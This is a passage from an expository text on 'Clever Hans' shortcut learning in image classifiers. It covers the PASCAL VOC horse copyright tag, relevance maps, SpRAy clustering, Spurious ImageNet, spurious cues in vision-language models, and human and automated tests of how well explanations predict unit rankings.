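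Average precision depends only on which places the horses occupy. Swapping the horses in first and second place leaves it at 0.92, and two classifiers can both reach 0.92 with different horses in fourth place. A high value is therefore not evidence that better examples of horses rank higher, whereas a high correlation with typicality is. Average precision also doesn't measure why a photograph got its score.

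### The two classifiers

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared an older type of classifier with a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. Researchers had used the collection for years to compare classifiers. One photograph can belong to several classes, such as "horse" and "person".

The older type, a Fisher vector classifier, first summarises the edges in many overlapping patches of a photograph, then compares each patch with 256 typical kinds of patch from the training photographs. It records how common each kind is and how the patches differ from it. It does this for the whole photograph and for seven parts of it, including each quarter. This produces about 330,000 numbers, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of them.

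The deep network had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Bach and colleagues then trained it further on PASCAL VOC photographs from 2012. These are the average precisions of both classifiers on the 2007 test photographs:

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
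| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The deep network was much better overall, but only about one percentage point better on horses. Someone searching for horses could reasonably have concluded from these figures that either classifier would work.

### From the score back to the pixels

To find out which pixels had raised a score, Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the class score and passes it back through the calculation, dividing it at each step among the numbers that contributed to it. If a unit's share of the score is 2, and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to that unit, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. In general, input i receives

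R_i = sum over j of (z_ij / sum over k of z_kj) × R_j

where R_j is the share of unit j in the next layer and z_ij is the contribution of input i to that unit. At the end, every pixel has a share, called its relevance, and the shares form a map of the photograph. Positive values mark evidence for the class and negative values mark evidence against it.

With Fisher vectors, the method could trace the score only to whole patches, so it spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which made the maps coarser. The version that gave the best maps also included a correction to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, so the relevances no longer added up exactly to the score.

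A map can look plausible without showing what the classifier relies on, so Bach and colleagues tested these maps by replacing parts of each photograph with random patterns, starting with the most relevant part according to the map. The score fell faster than when they replaced parts in random order, which is evidence that the maps identified regions that mattered to the classifier.

For one photograph of a horse, the deep network's relevance map highlighted the animal and its rider. Almost all the relevance in the Fisher vector map was in the bottom left corner, which contained a small source tag with a copyright notice. The same corner stood out when Bach and colleagues averaged the maps of many horse photographs. They also found that the Fisher vector classifier similarly relied on the water below the boat to recognize boats.

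In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) returned to the case and reported that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, all from the same horse-themed website. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language, as *The Clever Hans Mirage* recounts. Researchers now use "Clever Hans" for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons.

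### Removing and adding the tag

The maps suggested that the tag raised the horse score, and Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing photographs. They removed the tag from a photograph of a horse and added one to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier gave these answers:

| | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | Horse | Not a horse |
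| Sports car on a meadow | Horse | Not a horse |

In these four images, the answer depended on the tag, not on whether there was a horse. The deep network's score for a horse photograph barely changed when the tag was removed, so the two classifiers had reached similar average precisions in different ways.

This is strong evidence because the two versions of each picture differ only in the tag. The meadow was in both versions, so it cannot explain why the car's classification changed to "horse". It could still have contributed, and the tag might not have been enough on a car in a city street. The edits also cover only a few pictures. Removing the tag from every horse photograph and recomputing the average precision would show how much the whole ranking depended on the tag.

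The tag explains only part of the ranking. Every horse photograph has equal weight in the average precision, so the tagged fifth can contribute at most 20 of the 80 percentage points. Most of the untagged horses must have ranked fairly high too. Many of those photographs were from riding competitions, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used hurdles as evidence for a horse.

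They suggest two reasons why the classifiers differed. The Fisher vector classifier has separate numbers for each quarter of a photograph, which makes it easy to learn that a certain pattern in the bottom left corner tends to appear in photographs of horses. The PASCAL VOC training set is also fairly small and lacks diversity, whereas the deep network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses. A deep network trained only on the PASCAL VOC photographs might also have learned to use the tag, so the comparison does not show that deep networks are immune to such faults.

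### Grouping the maps

Inspecting thousands of maps by hand is slow, and a person may overlook a pattern that occurs in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the maps of one class by similarity:

1. Compute the relevance map of every photograph in the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 numbers.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
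4. Find groups of maps that have many links to one another and few to the rest.
5. Inspect examples from each group.

The fourth step uses a table L with one row and one column for each map. The entry for two different maps is −1 if they are linked and 0 if they are not, and each map's entry with itself is its number of links. Suppose we give every map i a value v_i. Multiplying the table by these values produces, for each map,

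(Lv)_i = sum over the maps j linked to i of (v_i − v_j)

If all maps in a group have the same value and no links lead out of the group, every difference is zero. Each separate group therefore adds one zero to the table's eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a solution other than all zeros. Four maps that form two linked pairs have eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Groups of real maps usually have a few links between them, so Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. They rescaled the table, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

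For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and the researchers identified four strategies. One group of maps highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The deep network's maps formed a single group. The photographs also formed a single group when the researchers grouped them without maps, because the tag covers too few pixels to have much effect on the similarity of two photographs.

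The method also exposed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by hand. The network needed square inputs, so they had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue strips above and below the picture, and one group of maps highlighted these strips. When the researchers filled the strips with random noise instead, the average aeroplane score for these photographs fell sharply. Plain colours lowered it less, especially sky blue. In photographs without aeroplanes, strips in a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score.

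The network therefore had its own Clever Hans fault in the aeroplane class, where its average precision was 88.08%, although it did not rely mainly on the strips.

SpRAy still needs a person to decide whether a group reflects a good or bad reason, and misleading maps would produce misleading groups. It also compares the maps position by position. The tag and the strips were easy to group because they were always in roughly the same place. A sofa that helps a classifier recognise cats could be anywhere in the photograph, so the maps that highlight it might not form a clear group.

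### What the ranking could have revealed

Researchers used the collection as a benchmark for about eight years before anyone noticed the tags, probably because people checking photographs of horses tend to look at the horses. Anyone who looked closely at the top-ranked images might have seen the tags and become suspicious.

The ranking alone could not show whether a classifier was responding to horses or to tags, because the tags appeared on photographs of horses and either kind of classifier would rank those photographs high. Comparing tagged and untagged horses helps a little. When Lapuschkin and colleagues did this, the Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network. But photographs from one website may share other features, such as a clear view of the animal, that could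 also raise their scores.

Such a comparison can be misleading. Both classifiers detected more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but according to the maps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles as evidence. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. A horse that jumps towards the camera also looks tall and narrow, so the hurdle and this pose usually occur together. Removing the hurdles from the photographs would be a stronger test than the maps, because it would separate the effect of the hurdle from that of the pose.

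### The same fault in newer models

The horse tag was still a standard example in 2026. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites it alongside a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and warns that such faults are also common in medical applications. Recent experiments have found such faults in models trained on far more images than PASCAL VOC contains.

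One of these models is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined why CLIP's representations of two photographs of garbage trucks were similar. They used an existing version of relevance propagation for pairs of images and found part of the similarity came from a logo in the lower left corner of both photographs. The work appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

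To measure the effect on decisions, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck. They then inserted the logo into every photograph in the test set, a larger version of the test that added the source tag to the sports car. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The drop was modest, so the representations of most trucks evidently contained enough other information for the classifier to choose the right label.

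Two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the garbage truck itself, but on photographs of fish their maps highlighted the people. When Kauffmann and colleagues tested them only on photographs with people and balanced the kinds of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. This is weaker evidence than the logo test, because photographs with people may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

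As with the horses, overall accuracy concealed a problem in a chest X-ray classifier, but this one was more serious. The classifier was built on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and distinguished COVID-19 patients from others with an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two groups. The images came from two collections, one of which contained no COVID-19 patients. The classifier labelled every image in that collection correctly, but in the other it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without the disease. The maps showed that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because of written annotations on the images.

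Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, created a fault of this kind on purpose. They trained small classifiers on the representations of three networks, using ImageNet photographs of ten classes. During training, they also wrote the name of the correct class across the photographs as a transparent watermark. They then tested the classifiers on photographs with the wrong word and measured how much the accuracy fell:

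| Photographs and watermark | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with the word "husky" | 42% | 16% | 0% |
| Goldfish with the word "church" | 24% | 12% | 0% |

These figures show that the training images are not the only cause of the fault, since all three classifiers had the same opportunity to use the words and only the one built on DINOv2 was unaffected. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 differed because it learned from images alone, whereas CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. The figures do not measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, because the training encouraged it and the researchers selected pairs with large effects.

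Researchers can also remove the object and keep its surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied this test to LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The model wrongly reported the missing object in 61.2% of images that showed only the background, 64.8% of images where the object had been painted over, and 56.0% of images that kept only an accompanying cue. Additional training to weaken the association between objects and their surroundings reduced these error rates to between 12% and 23%, depending on the method and the test. But removing all use of context would not necessarily improve a model, because the surroundings can help it recognise an object that is present.

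## Ranking photographs by the parts of a class score

The relevance maps of the horse photographs divided each class score among the pixels. Researchers can also divide a score among the features in a network's last hidden layer, then rank the images by each part instead of by the total.

Suppose that layer has only two units, one for a hummingbird's body and one for the feeders that people hang in gardens to attract hummingbirds. The class "hummingbird" gives them weights of 2 and 1:

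| Photograph | Body unit | Feeder unit | Score | Part from the body | Part from the feeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Photographs A and B tie in the class ranking, but A ranks higher on the body part of the score and B on the feeder part. The total doesn't show that 8 of B's 10 points come from the feeder rather than the bird.

A spurious feature is something that often appears with a class in the data but is not part of it, such as a feeder in photographs of hummingbirds. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for such features in all 1,000 ImageNet classes by ranking training photographs by parts of the logit. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a classifier predict the class even when the object is missing.

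### Splitting the hummingbird score

In a real network the units have no labels, and a single unit may respond to several things. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore split the logit along combinations of units. For hummingbirds, the method works as follows:

1. Pass every training photograph of a hummingbird through the network and multiply the value of each unit in the last hidden layer by its weight for "hummingbird". Each photograph x now has a list of numbers a(x), which add up to its logit apart from a constant b.
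2. Average these lists over all the hummingbird photographs to get ā.
3. Find the main directions in which the lists vary, using principal component analysis. The first direction, v_1, is the one along which the photographs differ most. The next, v_2, captures as much of the remaining variation as possible at right angles to v_1, and so on. Every direction has length 1.
4. Compute how much each direction adds to the logit of each photograph.
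5. Rank the photographs by each of these parts.

The formulas for step 4 are

part_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (a(x) − ā))

logit(x) = part_1(x) + … + part_n(x) + (sum of the entries of ā) + b

The last two terms are the same for every photograph, so any difference between two hummingbird logits comes from the parts. For example, a network might have two units, hummingbird weights (1, 1), directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), an average of (5, 4) and b = 0. A photograph with the list (6, 7) differs from the average by (1, 3). Its first part is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and its second is 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. Adding these to the constant, 5 + 4 = 9, gives a logit of 13, the same as calculating it directly as 6 + 7.

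The parts would add up exactly to the score for any set of directions at right angles to each other, so the exact sum doesn't make the parts meaningful. Photographs A and B have the lists (6, 4) and (2, 8), so they differ when we split their scores unit by unit. If we instead split the scores along (1, 1) and (1, −1), rescaled to length 1, the photographs tie in both parts.

The method uses the main directions of variation because they tend to pick out subgroups of a class. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. If several units respond to feeders, these photographs will lie apart from the rest, and one of the main directions is likely to point towards them.

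### Inspecting the top of each ranking

The network had 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, so each class had far more directions than anyone could inspect. For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey picture and changed its pixels to make that direction's part of the logit as large as possible. They kept the ten directions whose resulting pictures got the highest probability for the class.

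This step required a network trained to resist adversarial images, because the same procedure produces meaningless noise in an ordinary network. But the robust network labelled only 57.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with over 80% for most of the ordinary networks examined later.

A machine learning researcher then looked at the artificial picture for each direction, the five training photographs at the top of its ranking, and heatmaps of the pixels that mattered for that part. The researcher marked the direction as spurious if the artificial picture mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000. A second person reviewed the marked directions and removed any they disagreed with, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.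 There are probably more spurious features, because nobody rechecked the directions the first person had passed.

For hummingbirds, the photographs ranked highest by the second direction showed birds at feeders, and that direction's artificial picture showed a feeder with no bird. This is much better evidence than finding a feeder in the top photographs of the ordinary class ranking, because the arithmetic shows that this direction's part of the score raised the total for those photographs. But people still had to guess what that part responds to from pictures that usually contained both a bird and a feeder.

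### Feeders without hummingbirds

To test the guess, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the class object. They ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the relevant part of the logit. From the top results, they kept the photographs that lacked the object but were still assigned to the class by the robust network and three ordinary ones. The number left per class ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car".

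All four networks labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, walls with graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They chose "hummingbird" even when the feeders had bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Water jets led them to label fountains as fireboats, because jets were more common in the training photographs of fireboats.

The search also corrected the description of the hummingbird part. Many of the photographs it found showed red flowers, which hummingbird feeders often imitate. OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so the researchers had to collect more from the photo site Flickr. The part evidently responds to something that feeders and red flowers share. Nobody could have established this from the five training photographs alone.

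Since the researchers kept only photographs that the networks had mislabelled, this collection proves that the error happens but not how often. A smaller test gives a better idea of the rate. They collected ten photographs for each of three classes without using any network to choose them, then gave them to the robust network. They also tested a corrected version, called SpuFix, which subtracts the spurious parts from the logit whenever these are positive:

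| Photographs without the object | Named the class | Named it after correction | Average probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeders ("hummingbird") | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Buildings by a canal ("gondola") | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| US flags ("flagpole") | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Thirty photographs is a small sample, but together the two checks nearly establish why the network made these errors. The object was absent, so it could not have raised the score, and removing the suspected part eliminated most of the wrong answers. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the correction lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Some of the lost answers had been right for the wrong reason, such as when cropping had left the hockey puck out of the picture.

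### A benchmark that is itself a ranking

Neuhaus and colleagues then built a larger test, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Two people confirmed that each photograph contained the feature but not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the object's class.

The test compares these photographs with ordinary ImageNet photographs of the class. Its measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird probability than a randomly chosen photograph of a feeder alone. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random order gives 0.5. These are the averages over the 100 classes:

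| Network | Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet only | 0.943 |
| EVA-Giant | Other large collections, then 1,000 classes | 0.919 |

The larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Training on it encourages a network to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird, which probably explains much of the improvement. Further training on the 1,000 classes undid part of that improvement. The design of the network mattered less, and vision transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks.

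The four networks used in selecting the photographs will do worse on them than networks that make different mistakes, so comparisons between networks need some caution. SpuFix improved ordinary networks only slightly. Neuhaus and colleagues transferred it by finding the direction in each network that best matched the spurious part in the robust network, which raised the first ConvNeXt-L in the table from 0.803 to 0.819.

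The AUC can also be high when the classifier mislabels most of the photographs that lack the object. For "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L with both kinds of training reached an AUC of 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". This is possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and the photographs with a quill usually scored higher still. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69, and the network labelled every photograph without a puck as "puck". The puck is tiny or invisible in many training photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what one looks like and relies on the players and the rink.

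### Ranking by single units

A year earlier, Singla and Feizi (2021) had used single units as the parts in *Salient ImageNet*. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they averaged every unit's value over the training photographs that a robust network assigned to the class, multiplied the average by the unit's weight, and selected the five units with the highest products. They ranked the photographs by each selected unit's value and showed the top five, with heatmaps, to five paid online workers. The workers decided by majority whether the unit responded to the object itself or to something else.

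They judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, and these were spread over 93 classes. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". To check that five photographs were enough, Singla and Feizi took the class's 65 photographs with the highest values and asked other workers to compare the first five with the last five. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers saw the same feature in both groups.

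They then added random noise to the highlighted regions of the photographs and measured the drop in accuracy of an ordinary network. For "drake", a male duck, accuracy was 95.4% without noise. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on regions of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. This is strong evidence that the network used the water. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some region of the object.

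The noise test addresses a different question from the one about feeders. The duck is still in the photograph, so a large drop shows that damaging the water can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but not that water alone would produce the label "drake". The heatmaps are also blurry, so noise added to the water may reach the edges of the bird.

Neuhaus and colleagues argue that single units are a poor choice of parts because 2,048 units are shared among 1,000 classes, and the top units for a class often respond to the same photographs. When they applied both methods to Singla and Feizi's network, none of the top five units for "hummingbird" picked out the feeder, and three of the top five for "badger" had identical top photographs. Principal component analysis found more varied directions, as we would expect, since it keeps them at right angles to each other.

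In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) ranked each class's photographs by the values of its spurious units and compared a model's accuracy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs. Across 89 models, the accuracy gaps for the different classes were highly correlated, so the training photographs are probably a common cause. But the two groups of photographs may also differ in other ways, as with the tagged and untagged horses.

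The LENS Project, a public interactive website, lists the ten most important features of every ImageNet class for one network, with each feature's share of the logits. The features for "espresso" include black coffee, foam and a handle. The shares are totals over all images labelled as the class, so a feature with a share of 30% might add a little to the score of every espresso image or a lot to the scores of a few.

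### Two kinds of bag

Hoyt and Owen (2021) also ranked images along a class's main direction of variation, but without multiplying the units by their weights, in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*. They took the values of all units in a layer for the images of one class, found the first principal component, and chose its sign so that the class average scored higher than the average of all images. They describe the resulting order as running from the most to the least typical member of the class.

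Ranking the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST this way put purses with handles standing well above them at one end of the ranking for bags, and clutches and satchels at the other. The ranking for sandals separated flat ones from high-heeled ones. The two ends of the ranking for trousers did not differ much.

"Typical" is therefore a questionable name for the order. A high-heeled sandal is as good an example of a sandal as a flat one, and Hoyt and Owen did not compare the order with people's judgments of typicality. An image that matches the class average would appear near the middle of such a ranking, not at the top.

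The separation between the two kinds of bag was largest in the middle layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. The training labels don't distinguish the two kinds, and the network labelled 983 of 1,000 test bags correctly. So ranking images at several layers can reveal information that the network computes and later largely discards. To find out whether the heel still affects the sandal score, researchers would have to use the weights for "sandal" or edit the heels in the pictures.

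### An order the classifier need not use

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, studied how often a representation contains a direction that sorts images by some property, such as the age of a face or the size of a crowd. They took seven trained networks, fitted a direction to labelled images by linear regression, and measured the rank correlation on new images. For comparison, they repeated this with untrained copies of the networks and with a small additional network that could combine the units in non-linear ways:

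| Property | Untrained network | Single direction | Non-linear combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience faces) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Aesthetic rating (KonIQ-10k) | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

A single direction recovered nearly as much information about order as the non-linear combination did, except for some head positions. Such a direction was also easy to find. On the Adience faces, the difference between just two images, one from each end of the age range, gave a direction with a rank correlation of about 0.75.

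Such directions are so common that finding one is weak evidence about a classifier's reasons. Sonthalia and colleagues examined the representations and did not test whether any classifier used the directions. In the hummingbird network with weights 2 and 1, a direction can sort photographs perfectly even when their scores are identical. Suppose three photographs of increasingly old birds have the representations (1, 8), (2, 6) and (3, 4). Their values along the direction (1, −2) are −15, −10 and −5, so the direction sorts them by age, but all three have a hummingbird score of 10.

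In the last hidden layer, it is easy to check whether moving along the direction changes the class's score (its logit). We multiply each entry of the direction by the class's weight for that unit and add the results, here 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. A sum of zero means that moving along the direction does not change the score, however much the images vary along it. The method of Neuhaus and colleagues includes this check.

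A direction that affects the class score may not represent the property it was fitted to. Sonthalia and colleagues sorted photographs of crowds using a direction fitted to aesthetic ratings, and the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of people. A class score that depended on that direction could reflect beauty, the number of people or something that accompanies both.

### Spurious features in current models

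Recent image classifiers still depend on such features. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes a classifier's cues in words without access to its internal representation, found that one classifier recognised daisies more by the surrounding vegetation than by the flower. It also found that vision transformers relied even more on the scene, but these examples are qualitative, and Spurious ImageNet showed no such disadvantage for vision transformers.

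Many current systems answer questions about an image in words instead of outputting a score for each class. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, adapted the test to these vision-language models. They asked GPT-4 to list things that often appear near an object, then used a separate detection program to rank photographs by how clearly each thing was visible. For the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, they asked the vision-language model whether the object was present. This method needs no access to the model's internal representation, so it measures only the difference in answers and cannot divide a score into parts.

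These are the results for the same 100 ImageNet classes as in Spurious ImageNet, using the cue with the largest effect for each class:

| Model | Object absent, cue present: "yes" | Both absent: "yes" | Object and cue present: "yes" | Object present, cue absent: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 95.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% | 98.4% | 91.7% |
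| LLaVA-1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 93.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8% | 1.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% |

Qwen3.5, the newest of the five (February 2026), reported objects that weren't in the photograph about ten times as often when the cue was present. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it made false reports in 6.8% of photographs with the cue, compared with 13.5% for its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. The version tested has only nine billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. LLaVA's strongest cue for "bird" was again a feeder.

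Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the figures to compare models, because they chose the strongest cue separately for each model. Picking the largest of many measured effects also tends to exaggerate it, though a comparison with random rankings indicated that the effects were not just chance. *DASH* (2025) argues more broadly that tests for such false reports usually rely on fairly small labelled collections and can miss errors that occur in the open world.

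On the Spurious ImageNet photographs, Hosseini and colleagues instructed three of the models to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds. False reports rose from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Asking the models to describe the image before answering reduced the rates to 4.0% and 5.6%, but the models then also missed more objects that were present without their usual surroundings.

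Part of the cause seems to be how these models represent images, before any language is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the output of a model's image-processing network, and these classifiers also recognised objects less often when the usual cue was missing. The average gap was about six percentage points, similar to the gap for the complete Qwen2-VL model on the same photographs.

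## Judging an explanation by whether it predicts how a network ranks new images

In the experiments on spurious features, people looked at the top photographs of a ranking and guessed what a unit or a part of a score responded to. Researchers can also use rankings to test such guesses. If "dog faces" is a good description of a unit, someone who knows it should be able to tell which of two new photographs gives the unit a higher value. Researchers can check the answer against the network's ranking, so nobody has to decide whether the explanation sounds sensible.

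### Picking the photograph from the top of the ranking

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, gave people a test of this kind. They used GoogLeNet, one of the networks from the typicality study by Lake and colleagues, and treated each filter as one unit by averaging its values over the whole photograph. For each unit, they ranked photographs by its value. In the standard version, a participant saw nine reference images that gave the unit a high value and nine that gave it a low value. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking, came from the top.

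The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic images. A program made the synthetic images much as Neuhaus and colleagues had made their artificial picture of a feeder, by changing pixels to push the unit's value as high or as low as possible. Supporters of this method had argued that it isolates the feature that matters, whereas a photograph of a dog also contains fur, grass and a collar. The results did not bear this out:

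| Reference images | Real photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, 10 participants | 92% correct | 82% correct |
| Nine high and nine low, 23 participants | 91% | 72% |
| One high only, 23 participants | 73% | about 65% |

Random guessing gives 50%, and participants without reference images scored close to that. Real photographs helped more than synthetic images in every comparison. The size of their advantage is uncertain because accuracy with synthetic images differed by ten points between the two experiments. Experts did no better than laypeople. Units that earlier researchers had selected for their clear synthetic images were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

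One could object that real reference photographs have an unfair advantage when the test photographs are also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly need explanations of how networks respond to real images. This is a good reply if the aim is prediction, but the participants may have matched the photographs by overall look without working out which feature mattered. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and did not know how the participants had done it.

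### The middle of the ranking

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by taking the test photographs from the extreme ends of each ranking. They caution that the results may not hold for less extreme photographs.

Suppose a unit has a value of 10 for dog faces, 7 for car wheels and about 1 for everything else. In a collection with hundreds of dogs, the top nine photographs will all show dog faces. A participant who concludes that the unit responds to dog faces will be right about every pair with one image from each end of the ranking. But given a car wheel and a cat, the participant will probably choose the cat, because it looks more like a dog. If the unit contributes to the score for "sports car", its response to wheels may matter more for that score than its response to dogs.

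Rankings by class score have the same problem. An explanation can distinguish the best B from the worst without explaining why one ordinary B ranks above another, and most images in a ranking are ordinary.

### Covering part of a photograph

Top-ranked photographs also do not show which of several features matters when those features usually occur together. Dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so a participant who thinks a unit responds to faces will pick the right photograph even if the unit responds only to eyes.

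Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore changed the task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that gave a unit a very high value and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. Of all the possible positions for the square, they kept the two that left the unit's value highest and lowest. Participants saw nine reference images with high values and had to choose which covered version had the higher value. Both versions come from the same photograph, so a general resemblance between photographs is little help.

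The researchers tested 50 online participants with each kind of reference. Accuracy was 60% without reference images and between 66% and 68% with them, whether the references were real photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch.

People probably did better than chance without references because covering the main object usually lowers a unit's value more than covering the background. Always choosing the version that hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the version in which the square covers the area with less contrast. People who saw reference images did only about four percentage points better than these rules. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the small improvement, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the participants.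 They also repeated part of the earlier experiment online and again found that real photographs were more helpful than synthetic ones, so the online setting doesn't explain it either.

This result is more informative about explanations than the 92% in the earlier task. People who had seen a unit's top photographs could recognise other top photographs, but they could barely predict the effect of hiding part of a photograph. The test is fairly coarse, however. A large square can hide a dog's eyes and nose together, and in some pairs the two versions had similar values. Participants tended to do better when the values differed more.

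### Replacing the participants with a program

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. An earlier comparison of nine networks cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that performs the original task with photographs from the two ends of the ranking. The program's result is called the Machine Interpretability Score.

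The program relies on DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images are. For each pair of test photographs, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average similarity of each test photograph to the nine high reference photographs, and subtract its average similarity to the nine low ones. This gives d_high for the photograph from the top of the ranking and d_low for the one from the bottom.
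2. Calculate the probability of a correct choice, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(d_high − d_low))). The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises with the difference, and the researchers fitted it to the human results for 5% of the units.
3. Repeat this for 20 pairs and average the probabilities.

Suppose the photograph from the top has similarities of 0.6 to the high references and 0.3 to the low ones, while the photograph from the bottom has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. Then d_high is 0.3 and d_low is −0.1. If α were 6, the probability of a correct choice would be 1 / (1 + exp(−2.4)), or 0.92.

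The score correlated at 0.80 with the accuracy of human participants across the 767 units. Because only about 30 people judged each unit, noise in their answers would limit even an excellent measure to about 0.82. To test new predictions from the score, Zimmermann and colleagues selected the highest- and lowest-scoring units in two networks and tested 236 people on them. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring units. This is good evidence that the program can stand in for people on this task.

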